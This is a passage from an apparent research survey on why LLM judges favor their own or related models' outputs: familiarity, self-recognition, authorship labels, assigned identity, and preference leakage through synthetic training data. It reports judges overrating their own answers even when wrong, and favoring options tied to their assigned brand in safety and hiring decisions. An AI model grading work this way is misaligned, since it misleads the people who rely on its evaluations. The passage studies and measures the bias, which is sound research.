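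A model's own text has low perplexity for that model because it generated the text by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability. Wataoka and colleagues confirmed this for every judge whose perplexities they could measure. Low perplexity can explain self-preference only if judges also give predictable text more credit than it deserves. If familiarity is the whole explanation, a judge should not favor its own answer over an equally predictable one from another model.

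### Judges overrate likely sentences

*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested whether judges overrate likely text. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B scored sentences that already had human ratings. The sentences came from two tasks, describing structured data in English and correcting grammar. The researchers put the judge's scores and the human scores on the same scale and subtracted the human score from the judge's. Their bias score is the rank correlation between this difference and the sentence's log-probability. It is 0 if the judge's errors are unrelated to likelihood, and positive if the judge tends to overrate likely sentences.

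GPT-3.5's bias score was 0.38 on data descriptions and 0.43 on grammar, while Llama 2's scores were 0.17 and 0.21. Both judges were more biased when rating the relevance of data descriptions than when rating their fluency. Fluent sentences are more predictable, so likelihood is a better guide to fluency than to whether a sentence matches the data.

OpenAI didn't provide the likelihoods for GPT-3.5, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's instead. They found that GPT-3.5 overrated sentences that had a high likelihood under Llama 2. This suggests that some of the bias is a preference for conventional wording, which would help any model that writes conventionally, not just GPT-3.5.

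Ohi and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by adding the eight training examples with the most biased scores to the judge's prompt, along with their human scores. One test sentence, "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", ranked 541st of 568 in likelihood. People gave it 85 out of 100, while Llama 2 gave it 2.46 out of 5 before the correction and 4.32 after.

The correction lowered Llama 2's bias score on data descriptions from 0.17 with eight random examples to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's only from 0.38 to 0.32. The correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and human scores still rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The effects on grammar were smaller and mostly not significant. The method requires human scores for similar texts, and the examples take up space in every prompt. Ohi and colleagues suggested that likelihood might explain self-preference but left that question to later work.

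### The binning test

Wataoka and colleagues studied the question using votes from Chatbot Arena. For each pair of answers, they calculated the difference in perplexity to the judge and binned the pairs by it. Within each bin, they compared how often the judge picked answer A with how often people did. They then split the judge's verdicts by whether the judge had written answer A.

These invented numbers show what the test would find if familiarity were the whole explanation:

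| Perplexity of answer A compared with B | People pick A | Judge picks A, written by another model | Judge picks A, written by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| About equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Much higher | 40% | 20% | 20% |

This judge reacts to perplexity more strongly than people do, but the last two columns match, so authorship has no additional effect. The judge still favors itself overall because most of its own answers fall in the top row. If 70% are in the top row, 20% in the middle row and 10% in the bottom row, the judge picks its own answers 68% of the time and people pick them 56% of the time.

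Four of the six judges tested (two Vicuna models, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b) roughly followed this pattern. They preferred predictable answers more strongly than people did, and at a given perplexity difference they treated their own answers much like other answers. The exceptions were dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text.

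The test leaves out GPT-4, the most biased judge in the study, because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for it or for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of the four judges that fit the pattern, only Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b had shown much self-preference. The researchers added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as judges, and these also reacted to perplexity more strongly than people did. But Chatbot Arena had no votes on these models' answers, so the researchers couldn't compare how the models judged those answers with how they judged others'.

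### Predictability and family favoritism

Awuni and colleagues tested the explanation on somewhat newer models and on families instead of single models. Their first regression predicted a judge's support for an answer from whether the judge and the candidate model that wrote the answer share a family. It controlled for the candidate's strength, the answer's length and style, and the identities of the judge and candidate. They then added the answer's likelihood advantage, which is the average log-probability the judge assigns to it minus the average it assigns to the competing answer.

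Adding likelihood to the regression reduced the coefficient for sharing a family from 0.299 to 0.116, the 61% reduction mentioned earlier. The odds of support for a judge's own family were 1.35 times those for other families before likelihood was included, and 1.12 times after. The remaining effect was significant (p = 0.006).

Awuni and colleagues point out that the 61% is not the share of favoritism that familiarity causes. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients even if it explains none of the original effect. Likelihood may also stand in for other traits that a family shares, such as a way of organizing an answer, if those traits make the text more predictable to related judges. The 61% could also be too low, because the researchers measured likelihood on only the first 400 characters of each answer, and a rough measure of predictability would leave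 some of its effect in the family coefficient.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that perplexity also explains only part of a different bias, judges' preference for English answers over answers in other languages. The judge's preference had a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log perplexity, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, the judge M-Prometheus-14B was still more inclined to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

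### A weaker link in rubric grading

Pombal and colleagues concluded that self-preference in rubric grading has little to do with perplexity. For each of their nine open-weight judges, they sorted the outputs of all twelve candidates into four equal groups by perplexity. They recalculated the over-passing ratio within each group, so that a judge's own outputs were compared with others of roughly similar predictability. If familiarity explained the bias, the ratio should fall to 1.

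Only the most predictable quarter gives usable results, because a judge's own outputs rarely fall in the other three. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio in the third quarter was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44. The middle column below is a simple average of the nine judges' overall ratios, added for comparison:

| Test set | Average ratio for all outputs | Ratio in the most predictable quarter (95% interval) |
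|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) |

These results weaken the familiarity explanation less than the conclusion suggests. On IFEval, the bias disappears among outputs of similar perplexity, as the explanation predicts. On HealthBench, the nine judges had no average bias to explain. Only LiveCodeBench is a counterexample, and even there the ratio is somewhat lower than the overall average. Sorting into quarters also matches outputs only coarsely, so a judge's own programs could still be the most predictable within the top quarter.

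Pombal and colleagues found stronger links with self-recognition and length than with perplexity. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. They suggest that long outputs are harder to evaluate. Length made little difference on IFEval. The length analysis covers all twelve judges, including GPT-5 with its overall ratio of 20, so the length figures aren't directly comparable with those for perplexity.

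The type of task may account for much of the disagreement between the studies. Wataoka et al. and Awuni et al. had judges compare answers to open-ended requests, where a slight preference for familiar wording can decide a close comparison. On LiveCodeBench, a judge can miss a bug because the program is long or because the judge would make the same mistake, and familiar wording matters less in those cases. The studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest, since Awuni et al. and Pombal et al. both found some favoritism that perplexity didn't explain.

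### Predictable text may also be better

All of these analyses are correlational, and predictable text may also be better. Grammatical errors, false statements and contradictions can raise perplexity, so a judge that scored answers only on quality would often prefer the more predictable one. Wataoka and colleagues partly address this by comparing judges with human voters, but the voters may have missed errors that the judges detected.

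Low perplexity doesn't guarantee quality either. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared several passages written by models. The two with the lowest perplexities were one that consisted of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure. A well-formed sentence had the highest perplexity, partly because it used the word "carrot" in an unusual context.

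To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build such pairs of stories. They used a single writer, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, and tried three ways to get less predictable stories from it. The two researchers then rated sample pairs from 1 to 5 for coherence, completeness and fit to the prompt, without knowing which story was which:

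| Method | Drop in average log-probability per token | Ratings of the stories meant to be less predictable | Ratings of the stories paired with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an improbable story | −0.03 | not rated | not rated |
| Make the model's word choices more random | 0.77 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Pick the less predictable of two ordinary stories | 0.18 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

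Asking for improbable stories didn't make them less predictable. Choosing words more randomly did make them less predictable, but it damaged the stories. In one, a map showed a river that hadn't existed for centuries, and the narrator then asked how the river could be missing from the map. Choosing among ordinary stories changed predictability only a little, and two of the four less predictable stories the researchers rated had serious breaks in logic.

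In six of the eight pairs, the raters thought the more predictable story was better. Eight pairs are too few for firm conclusions, especially as the researchers chose four of them for large differences in predictability. But a judge that agreed with the raters would look biased toward familiar text even though its choices were reasonable. The researchers never showed the pairs to a judge because the pairs failed the quality standard set in advance.

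The most random method produced a difference of 0.77, close to the 0.69 that Awuni and colleagues found between same-family and other-family answers. The comparison is rough because the readers and texts differed. Still, it suggests that a realistic difference in predictability is hard to create without affecting quality, at least with a small model as the writer.

### Changing the judge instead of the text

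Keeping the texts the same and changing the judge avoids this problem. In their main study, Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each later stage of training. All the judges from one family compared the same 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

Training made the models' own writing more predictable. Measured with the other family's base model, stories by the trained OLMo-2 models were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than stories by their base model, and stories by the trained Zephyr models were 24% to 25% less surprising. But training hardly changed how much the models favored predictable stories as judges. In the main estimates, it raised no judge's probability of picking the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point when the judge was prompted to choose the better story.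 The data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs with the largest differences.

The preference was also small to begin with. On an average pair, the OLMo-2 base model leaned toward the more predictable story by about 2.5 points, and Zephyr's base model showed no clear preference. The wording of the question mattered more. One trained Zephyr judge preferred an intact story to the same words in random order 88% of the time when asked which was better, but chose the scrambled version 87% of the time when asked which was more creative.

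These results are evidence against a strong general preference for predictable text, but only in small models judging very short stories. No judge read stories from its own family, so the study doesn't test self-preference. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, and the more predictable one was usually from the later stage, so it's hard to tell whether a judge was reacting to predictability or to some other effect of training.

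A more direct test would use pairs of answers that two judges rank in opposite order of predictability, with neither judge having written either answer. Both judges would read the same pair, so if each consistently preferred the answer it found more predictable, the quality of the answers could not explain their disagreement. Adding answers written by the judges, matched for perplexity with answers by other models, would then show whether authorship has a separate effect. The two judges might still differ in other preferences, so the test would need many judges.

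*Perplexity Trap* (2025) provides causal evidence for a related kind of model, which search systems use to score how relevant a document is to a query. It estimated that lower perplexity raises a document's relevance score in most cases. These models don't write or reason about answers, so the result may not apply to LLM judges.

### Where the judge's attention goes

Chen and colleagues looked for a cause in the judge's attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. They used Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge each other's answers, and averaged the attention each judge gave to the tokens in each answer.

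Both judges gave more attention to the Instruct model's answers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the higher quality of those answers. But each judge also gave more attention to its own answers than the other judge gave to them, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this contributes to self-preference.

However, a judge might attend closely to a passage because it contains a mistake, so more attention doesn't necessarily mean approval. The researchers didn't change the attention weights to see whether the verdicts changed, so the extra attention could be a cause of self-preference or just another sign that the text is familiar. They also tested only two closely related models.

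## Self-recognition and stated authorship

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that LLM judges favor their own text because they recognize it. This is a stronger explanation than familiarity, since a judge could favor familiar text without identifying its author. Some experiments test for recognition using unlabeled text, while others bypass it by labeling each text with a true or false author.

### Recognition and preference in news summaries

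Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. XSUM pairs each article with a one-sentence summary written by a person, and CNN/DailyMail with a few lines of highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized the same articles. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and answered in separate calls which summary it had written and which was better.

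GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 struggled to distinguish its summaries from GPT-4's, and Llama 2 could distinguish its own only from those written by people. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to recognize its own, and it denied writing almost every summary, including its own.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer the authorship question correctly, using summaries of 500 articles. Both models reached more than 90% accuracy, and their self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Training on one collection carried over to the other.

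To check whether training of any kind would make the models favor themselves, the researchers also trained the same two models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. They trained others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All of these models fell on the same line as those trained on self-recognition.

The control models did not land above the line, which counts against the idea that training raises self-preference regardless of its effect on recognition. But this doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. Both questions present the same two summaries and take "1" or "2" as the answer, so a habit learned on one could carry over to the other. For example, a model trained to pick the longer summary may do so on both questions, and if its own summaries tend to be longer, both scores will rise. Habits learned in recognition training could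 carry over to the preference question in the same way.

Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support the claim that self-recognition causes self-preference but don't fully establish it. They also point out that the results of controlling for a feature like length are hard to interpret. If a model recognizes its own summaries by their length, then length is part of how it recognizes them, not a rival explanation for its preference.

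The researchers checked whether the trained models preferred their own summaries because training had improved their writing, and found that it hadn't. Excluding a few runs that produced garbled text, judges gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 over the old ones, where 0.5 is neutral.

### The preference disappears with a control

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their substitute-answer control, which compares a judge's votes for its own losing answers with its votes for other models' losing answers. They used GPT-5 to determine which summaries had lost.

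| Judge and collection | Losing summaries | Probability given to its own | Excess over other models' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 104 | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 114 | 46.8% | −22.2 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 173 | 50.0% | −19.8 |

GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries a little under a 50% chance of being the better one, but it gave other models' losing summaries a 67% to 70% chance. Neither judge favored its own losing summaries, and if anything, both rated them lower than those of other models.

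The reference judgment might explain part of the reversal. GPT-5 comes from the same developer as both judges. If it favors GPT-style summaries, it would rule against one only when the summary was clearly poor, while other models' summaries could lose over smaller faults. The judges' own losing summaries would then tend to be worse, which would justify their lower ratings. This effect may not be large enough to produce a 20-point gap.

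If the result holds, GPT-4 could usually recognize its own summaries without overrating them, so recognition alone isn't enough to produce self-preference. But the retest covers only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as OpenAI released them, and it doesn't explain why self-preference rose in the models trained in self-recognition.

Mahbub and Feng found that when a judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, the judge was more likely to prefer its own answer if it recognized it. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, explained their choices, and then judged pairs of answers. In a separate call, each judge was asked which answer it had written. Across about 6,700 comparisons, the correlation between recognizing the wrong answer and preferring it was 0.63.

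A shared belief could produce the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference even if recognition doesn't cause the preference. A judge tends to prefer an answer that repeats its own mistake, and the shared mistake is also a good reason to name that answer when asked which one it wrote. Mahbub and Feng rewrote answers to disguise their style and found that judges relied on agreement with the content as well as on style.

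### Can newer models recognize their own text?

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, concluded that LLMs mostly can't recognize their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then classified all the texts, one at a time, as its own or not.

Each model wrote a tenth of the texts, so a model that always answered "no" when asked whether it wrote a text would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never labeled a text as their own, while GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half of them.

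In a second test, the models chose each text's author from a list of all ten models. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked high-quality text with those brands. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it reasoned that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

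That example shows a weakness of the test. A model can fail to name itself because its information about model names is outdated, or because it tends not to claim credit, even if it responds differently to its own text. Asking it to choose between two texts avoids both problems.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on 21 models, the newest from late 2025. The models responded to 250 prompts covering summaries, conversation, safety questions and programming. When shown two responses, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out their own at least about 80% of the time on every type of task. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did worse than chance on several types.

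Scores below 50%, the level expected from guessing, suggest that models claim whichever response looks better. A model that did this would score high against weak rivals and below 50% against strong ones. The results fit this pattern, which Davidson and colleagues had described in 2024. Recognition accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each 100-point increase in a model's Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) rating relative to its rival's. When St. Amand and colleagues asked which response was better instead of who wrote it, the models that most often picked their own response were largely the ones that had most often recognized it.

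To see how much accuracy remained without a difference in Arena rating, the researchers estimated how well each model would recognize its own text against a rival with the same rating. For single responses, they gave equal weight to a model's own texts and other models' texts, so always answering "no" scores 50%.

| Model | Choosing between two responses | Judging one response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
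| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| Average of 23 model settings | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Some models have a moderate ability to identify their own text, mostly when they can compare it with another. But an average model's accuracy would drop to about 45% against a rival rated 100 points higher, because its tendency to pick the better response is stronger than its ability to recognize its own.

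Even the results against equally rated rivals may overstate recognition. Two models with the same rating can write very different responses, and a judge may prefer its own because the wording is familiar or because it agrees with the content. If it labels the response it prefers as its own, it will pass the recognition test. In that case self-preference causes the apparent recognition, the reverse of what Panickssery and colleagues proposed.

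### Training a model to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly. They trained three small models to recognize their own text and then had them rank responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. After training on pairs of responses, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own responses 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B instead ranked its own responses lower in five of seven versions of the training.

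To check whether the training had simply made the models more sensitive to differences in style, the researchers trained two models to claim another model's text as their own. Each model's preference shifted toward the text it had learned to claim. GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's responses 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked responses from the larger GPT-OSS 120B higher by 0.33 places.

This is better evidence than the original linear relationship, partly because ranking a whole set of responses is less like the training task than choosing "1" or "2". But the training still rewarded the model for selecting one kind of text, and the model may have learned to do that without treating the text as its own. Training GPT-OSS to answer "which response did Qwen write?" would test this possibility. If Qwen's responses rose just as far in the ranking, then calling them its own would have made no difference.

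### Signals inside the model

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for self-recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it passes from one layer to the next. They first tested whether Llama 3 8B Instruct could recognize its own text, and found that it relied heavily on length to tell its text from that of other models. When they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model mostly lost this ability and could reliably tell its own text only from text written by people. The base model couldn't make that distinction.

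Perplexity barely predicted which texts the model labeled as its own, with correlations of at most 0.16, although it would have been a useful cue. On one set of texts, the model's own continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs.

The researchers then took 290 pairs of texts that the model had attributed correctly and subtracted its average activations for the human texts from those for its own. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations pushes them toward the pattern for its own texts, and subtracting it pushes them away. When the researchers added enough of it in the middle layers, the model claimed to have written every text in the test. For example, it normally guessed that a journalist had written a news paragraph on election lawsuits, but with the direction added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

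Removing the direction cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model does use it. Adding the direction only while the model was reading one of two texts made the model more likely to claim to have written that text. It is less certain what the direction represents. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical, so it may partly represent sounding like a chatbot.

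*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found signs that a model can respond to its own text by one mechanism and report on it by another. Five models continued answers that they or the others had written. Each model's next-word predictions were most confident when it was continuing its own answer. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same effect when its text appeared in the user's message, where the answers a judge grades normally appear.

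In the second part, the researchers put the opening words of an answer into Llama's reply, such as "Haggis is" after a request to think of any food, and later asked whether someone else had supplied them. Llama often detected that someone had, and it did so by comparing the opening with a topic it had already selected while reading the request. When the researchers replaced the stored information about the request with that from "Describe haggis", Llama mostly stopped reporting that the opening came from someone else. This effect came entirely from parts of the activations unrelated to how surprising the text was.

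G. and Lindsey suggest that this could reconcile two findings. Wataoka and colleagues tied self-preference to perplexity, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that perplexity hardly affects claims of authorship. A judge could favor its own text because the text is unsurprising, yet answer wrongly when asked whether it wrote that text. But noticing an unplanned opening in the current reply is a different task from recognizing an old answer, and the experiment didn't measure ratings.

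### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Panickssery and colleagues also labeled the two summaries with their sources, sometimes correctly and sometimes swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for the GPT models on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

Chae and colleagues tested newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material with no prose style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients (events, characters, settings and points of style). The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Self-preference disappeared when the selections had no labels.

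For the labeled test, the researchers gave each judge 40 pairs of selections, one its own and one by another model, that it had scored almost equally without labels. The judge scored each selection separately, once with the label "your own selection" and once with "another language model". The prompt named no brands. These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
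|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges raised their scores for these selections and lowered them for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of selections labeled as its own (by 0.28), while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of the others (by 0.34).

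The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Simple favoritism would not explain the lower feasibility score. The label may also bring to mind expectations about what a model's proposals are usually like.

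A brand name can also affect a judge's scores when the brand isn't the judge's own, which makes self-preference harder to identify. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever of three models was judging. Claude therefore appeared to favor itself and Gemini appeared to penalize itself, though both may have been responding to the brands' reputations.

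### Changing the judge's identity

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, left the names alone and changed which model the judge was told it was. In their main test, a model saw a list of positive and negative words and matched each with one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini. The table shows how often GPT-4o's choices favored GPT, where 50% is neutral:

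| Setting for GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| Developer interface, no identity given | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| Developer interface, "you are ChatGPT" | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Developer interface, "you are" the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The website's hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT, but the developer interface adds no such line. GPT-4o had no favorite without that line, but favored the rival almost every time when it was given a false identity. The false identity had less effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was roughly neutral between the two when told it was GPT.

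Reputation can't fully explain these results, since the models also favored an invented model called Kingo when the instructions gave them that identity. Mentioning the name wasn't enough either, because "you are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for GPT. Lehr and colleagues also argue that role-playing doesn't explain the results, because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed them. That argument is weaker, since a model could play the part of a neutral ChatGPT and still favor GPT.

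Matching words with names differs greatly from grading answers, so the researchers also tested more realistic decisions. In one, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot for a hospital on a 7-point scale. When assigned the identity "ChatGPT", it rated a GPT-based chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-based one 4.61. When assigned "Gemini", it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. The 24 comparisons of this kind also covered job candidates and security software. In 20 of them, GPT-4o and Gemini significantly favored the option linked to their assigned identity.

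No model graded its own text in these tasks, but the results suggest that the same judge could treat a brand name differently on a company's website than through its API, which most benchmarks use.

Developers have started to test for such favoritism themselves. In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that takes a description of one behavior, writes many scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often it occurs. Self-preferential bias was one of four behaviors in its first benchmarks, which covered 16 models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

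### Do names and style work the same way?

On the evidence so far, a name and a familiar style seem more likely to affect the judge through separate mechanisms than through a single one. With a single mechanism, the judge would recognize its own text by its style and then treat it as if it were labeled "your own".

In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, labels changed the scores of selections that had no prose style to recognize. The selections still contained a trace of their source, since a simple classifier could identify the model that made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The judges either didn't detect that trace or didn't give higher scores for it.

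In the published scores, judges that responded more to authorship labels did not tend to favor themselves more without them. The correlation across the ten judges is about −0.1. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B responded most to the labels, yet without them it scored its own selections 0.90 points below the other models'. This suggests that labels and unlabeled text affect judges differently, but it is weak evidence because there are only ten judges and the unlabeled gaps include real differences in quality.

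Self-recognition alone also doesn't explain same-family favoritism well. Judges favor text by sibling models, which makes sense if they respond to style or shared beliefs. Recognition would explain this only if judges regularly mistook a sibling's text for their own.

Researchers could test this by adding the direction that Ackerman and Panickssery found to a judge's activations while the judge reads an unlabeled answer, then asking for a rating instead of an author. If the rating rose by about as much as it does under an "own" label, recognition and labels would probably share a mechanism. If the judge claimed to have written the answer but rated it the same, recognizing a text and favoring it would be separate.

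Most benchmarks leave model names out of the judging prompt, so labels are a bigger concern when the context identifies the work as the judge's own, for example when a model writes a draft and then critiques it in the same conversation.

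## Preference leakage through synthetic training data

A judge can also favor text that resembles its own writing when the text comes from another company's model. This is preference leakage, in which a student model scores higher than it deserves because the judge is related to the generator, the model that wrote the student's training data. The judge and generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other (inheritance), or they may belong to the same family. Li and colleagues, who introduced the term, measured the effect for all three relations.

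### One student, three teachers

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each model's answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from base models because the post-trained versions might already have learned from other models' outputs. The trained copies then answered 500 hard questions from Arena-Hard and 805 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three models that had written the training answers judged each pair of copies.

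The leakage score compares two judges on a pair of their students. For each student,

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

A student's excess is the percentage by which its win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Its average is 50%, so its excess is 10 percentage points, or 20% of the average. If there are no ties, the other student also wins 60% with its own teacher and 40% with the other, so the leakage score is 20%.

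When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the difference, in percentage points, between the win rates the two judges give the same student. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The difference is 18.3 points, and the score is 18.4%.

The table averages the scores from the two benchmarks. It includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers added in a follow-up:

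| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

On Arena-Hard, the scores for the GPT-4o–Gemini and Llama–Gemini pairs were significantly above zero for both students, while those for the GPT-4o–Llama pair were not. The size of the effect is less certain, since rewording the judging prompt raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 18.4% to 16.5%. Leakage also appeared in Chinese, where a Qwen-3-8B student averaged 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

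Li and colleagues suggest that leakage is usually higher on Arena-Hard because its questions are harder or of different types. Ties offer a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard allows ties, which the formula counts as a win for neither student. This lowers the average win rates, so the same gap between judges becomes a larger percentage of the average. If each tie counts as half a win, the Arena-Hard leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini falls from 28.7% to 17.7% with the Mistral students, slightly below the AlpacaEval figure. With the Qwen students it falls from 37.1% to 25.6%, still above AlpacaEval's 18.6%.

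### Why GPT-4o and Llama show no leakage

The score adds up the favoritism of two judges, so it can't show which judge is responsible. Human verdicts help here. Three annotators compared the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and the majority decided. The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues, from February 2025, gives the win rates of the first student in each pair on those questions:

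| Students compared | GPT-4o judges | Llama judges | Gemini judges | People judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 58.4% | 49.4% | 40.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 67.8% | 72.1% | 76.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama's against Gemini's | 46.0% | 39.0% | 17.1% | 36.0% |

In the first row, GPT-4o overrated its own student by 5.4 points and Gemini overrated its own by 12.8. In the last row, Llama gave its student 3 points more than people did, while Gemini gave its student 18.9 more. Most of the leakage in both pairs therefore came from Gemini.

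In the pair without leakage (middle row), GPT-4o overrated its student by 5.8 points, but Llama underrated its own by 10.1, so the two effects more than cancel. On all 805 questions the two judges nearly agreed, giving GPT-4o's student 61.6% and 60.3%. The sample of 100 is too small to establish that Llama penalizes its students, but these results don't suggest that it favors them much. In the last row, GPT-4o, which had taught neither student, rated Llama's student more favorably than Llama did.

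Li and colleagues suggest that a generator with a distinctive style gives its students more to copy, which could explain why Gemini leaks more than Llama, but they haven't measured distinctiveness. In 2025 they explained the missing leakage differently, proposing that GPT-4 models favor Llama's writing and therefore also that of its students. They cited the fact that GPT-4 picked Llama 2 over a group of other models 79.5% of the time, compared with 73.6% for people. But GPT-4 also called fewer ties, and excluding ties, both figures are about 81%. Against Claude alone, GPT-4 picked Llama 2 only slightly more often than people did (79.8% versus 76.2%). The version they published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, omits this explanation.

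### How close the relation has to be

To test the other relations, Li and colleagues used Mistral-7B students and varied the generator or the judge:

| Relation | Who writes the training data | Who judges | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o; Gemini 1.5 Flash | the same two models | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | Mistral students of those models | GPT-4o; Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.3% |
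| Inheritance, new prompts | Mistral students of those models | GPT-4o; Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | GPT-4o; Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4 Turbo; Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | GPT-4o; Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo; Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.8% |

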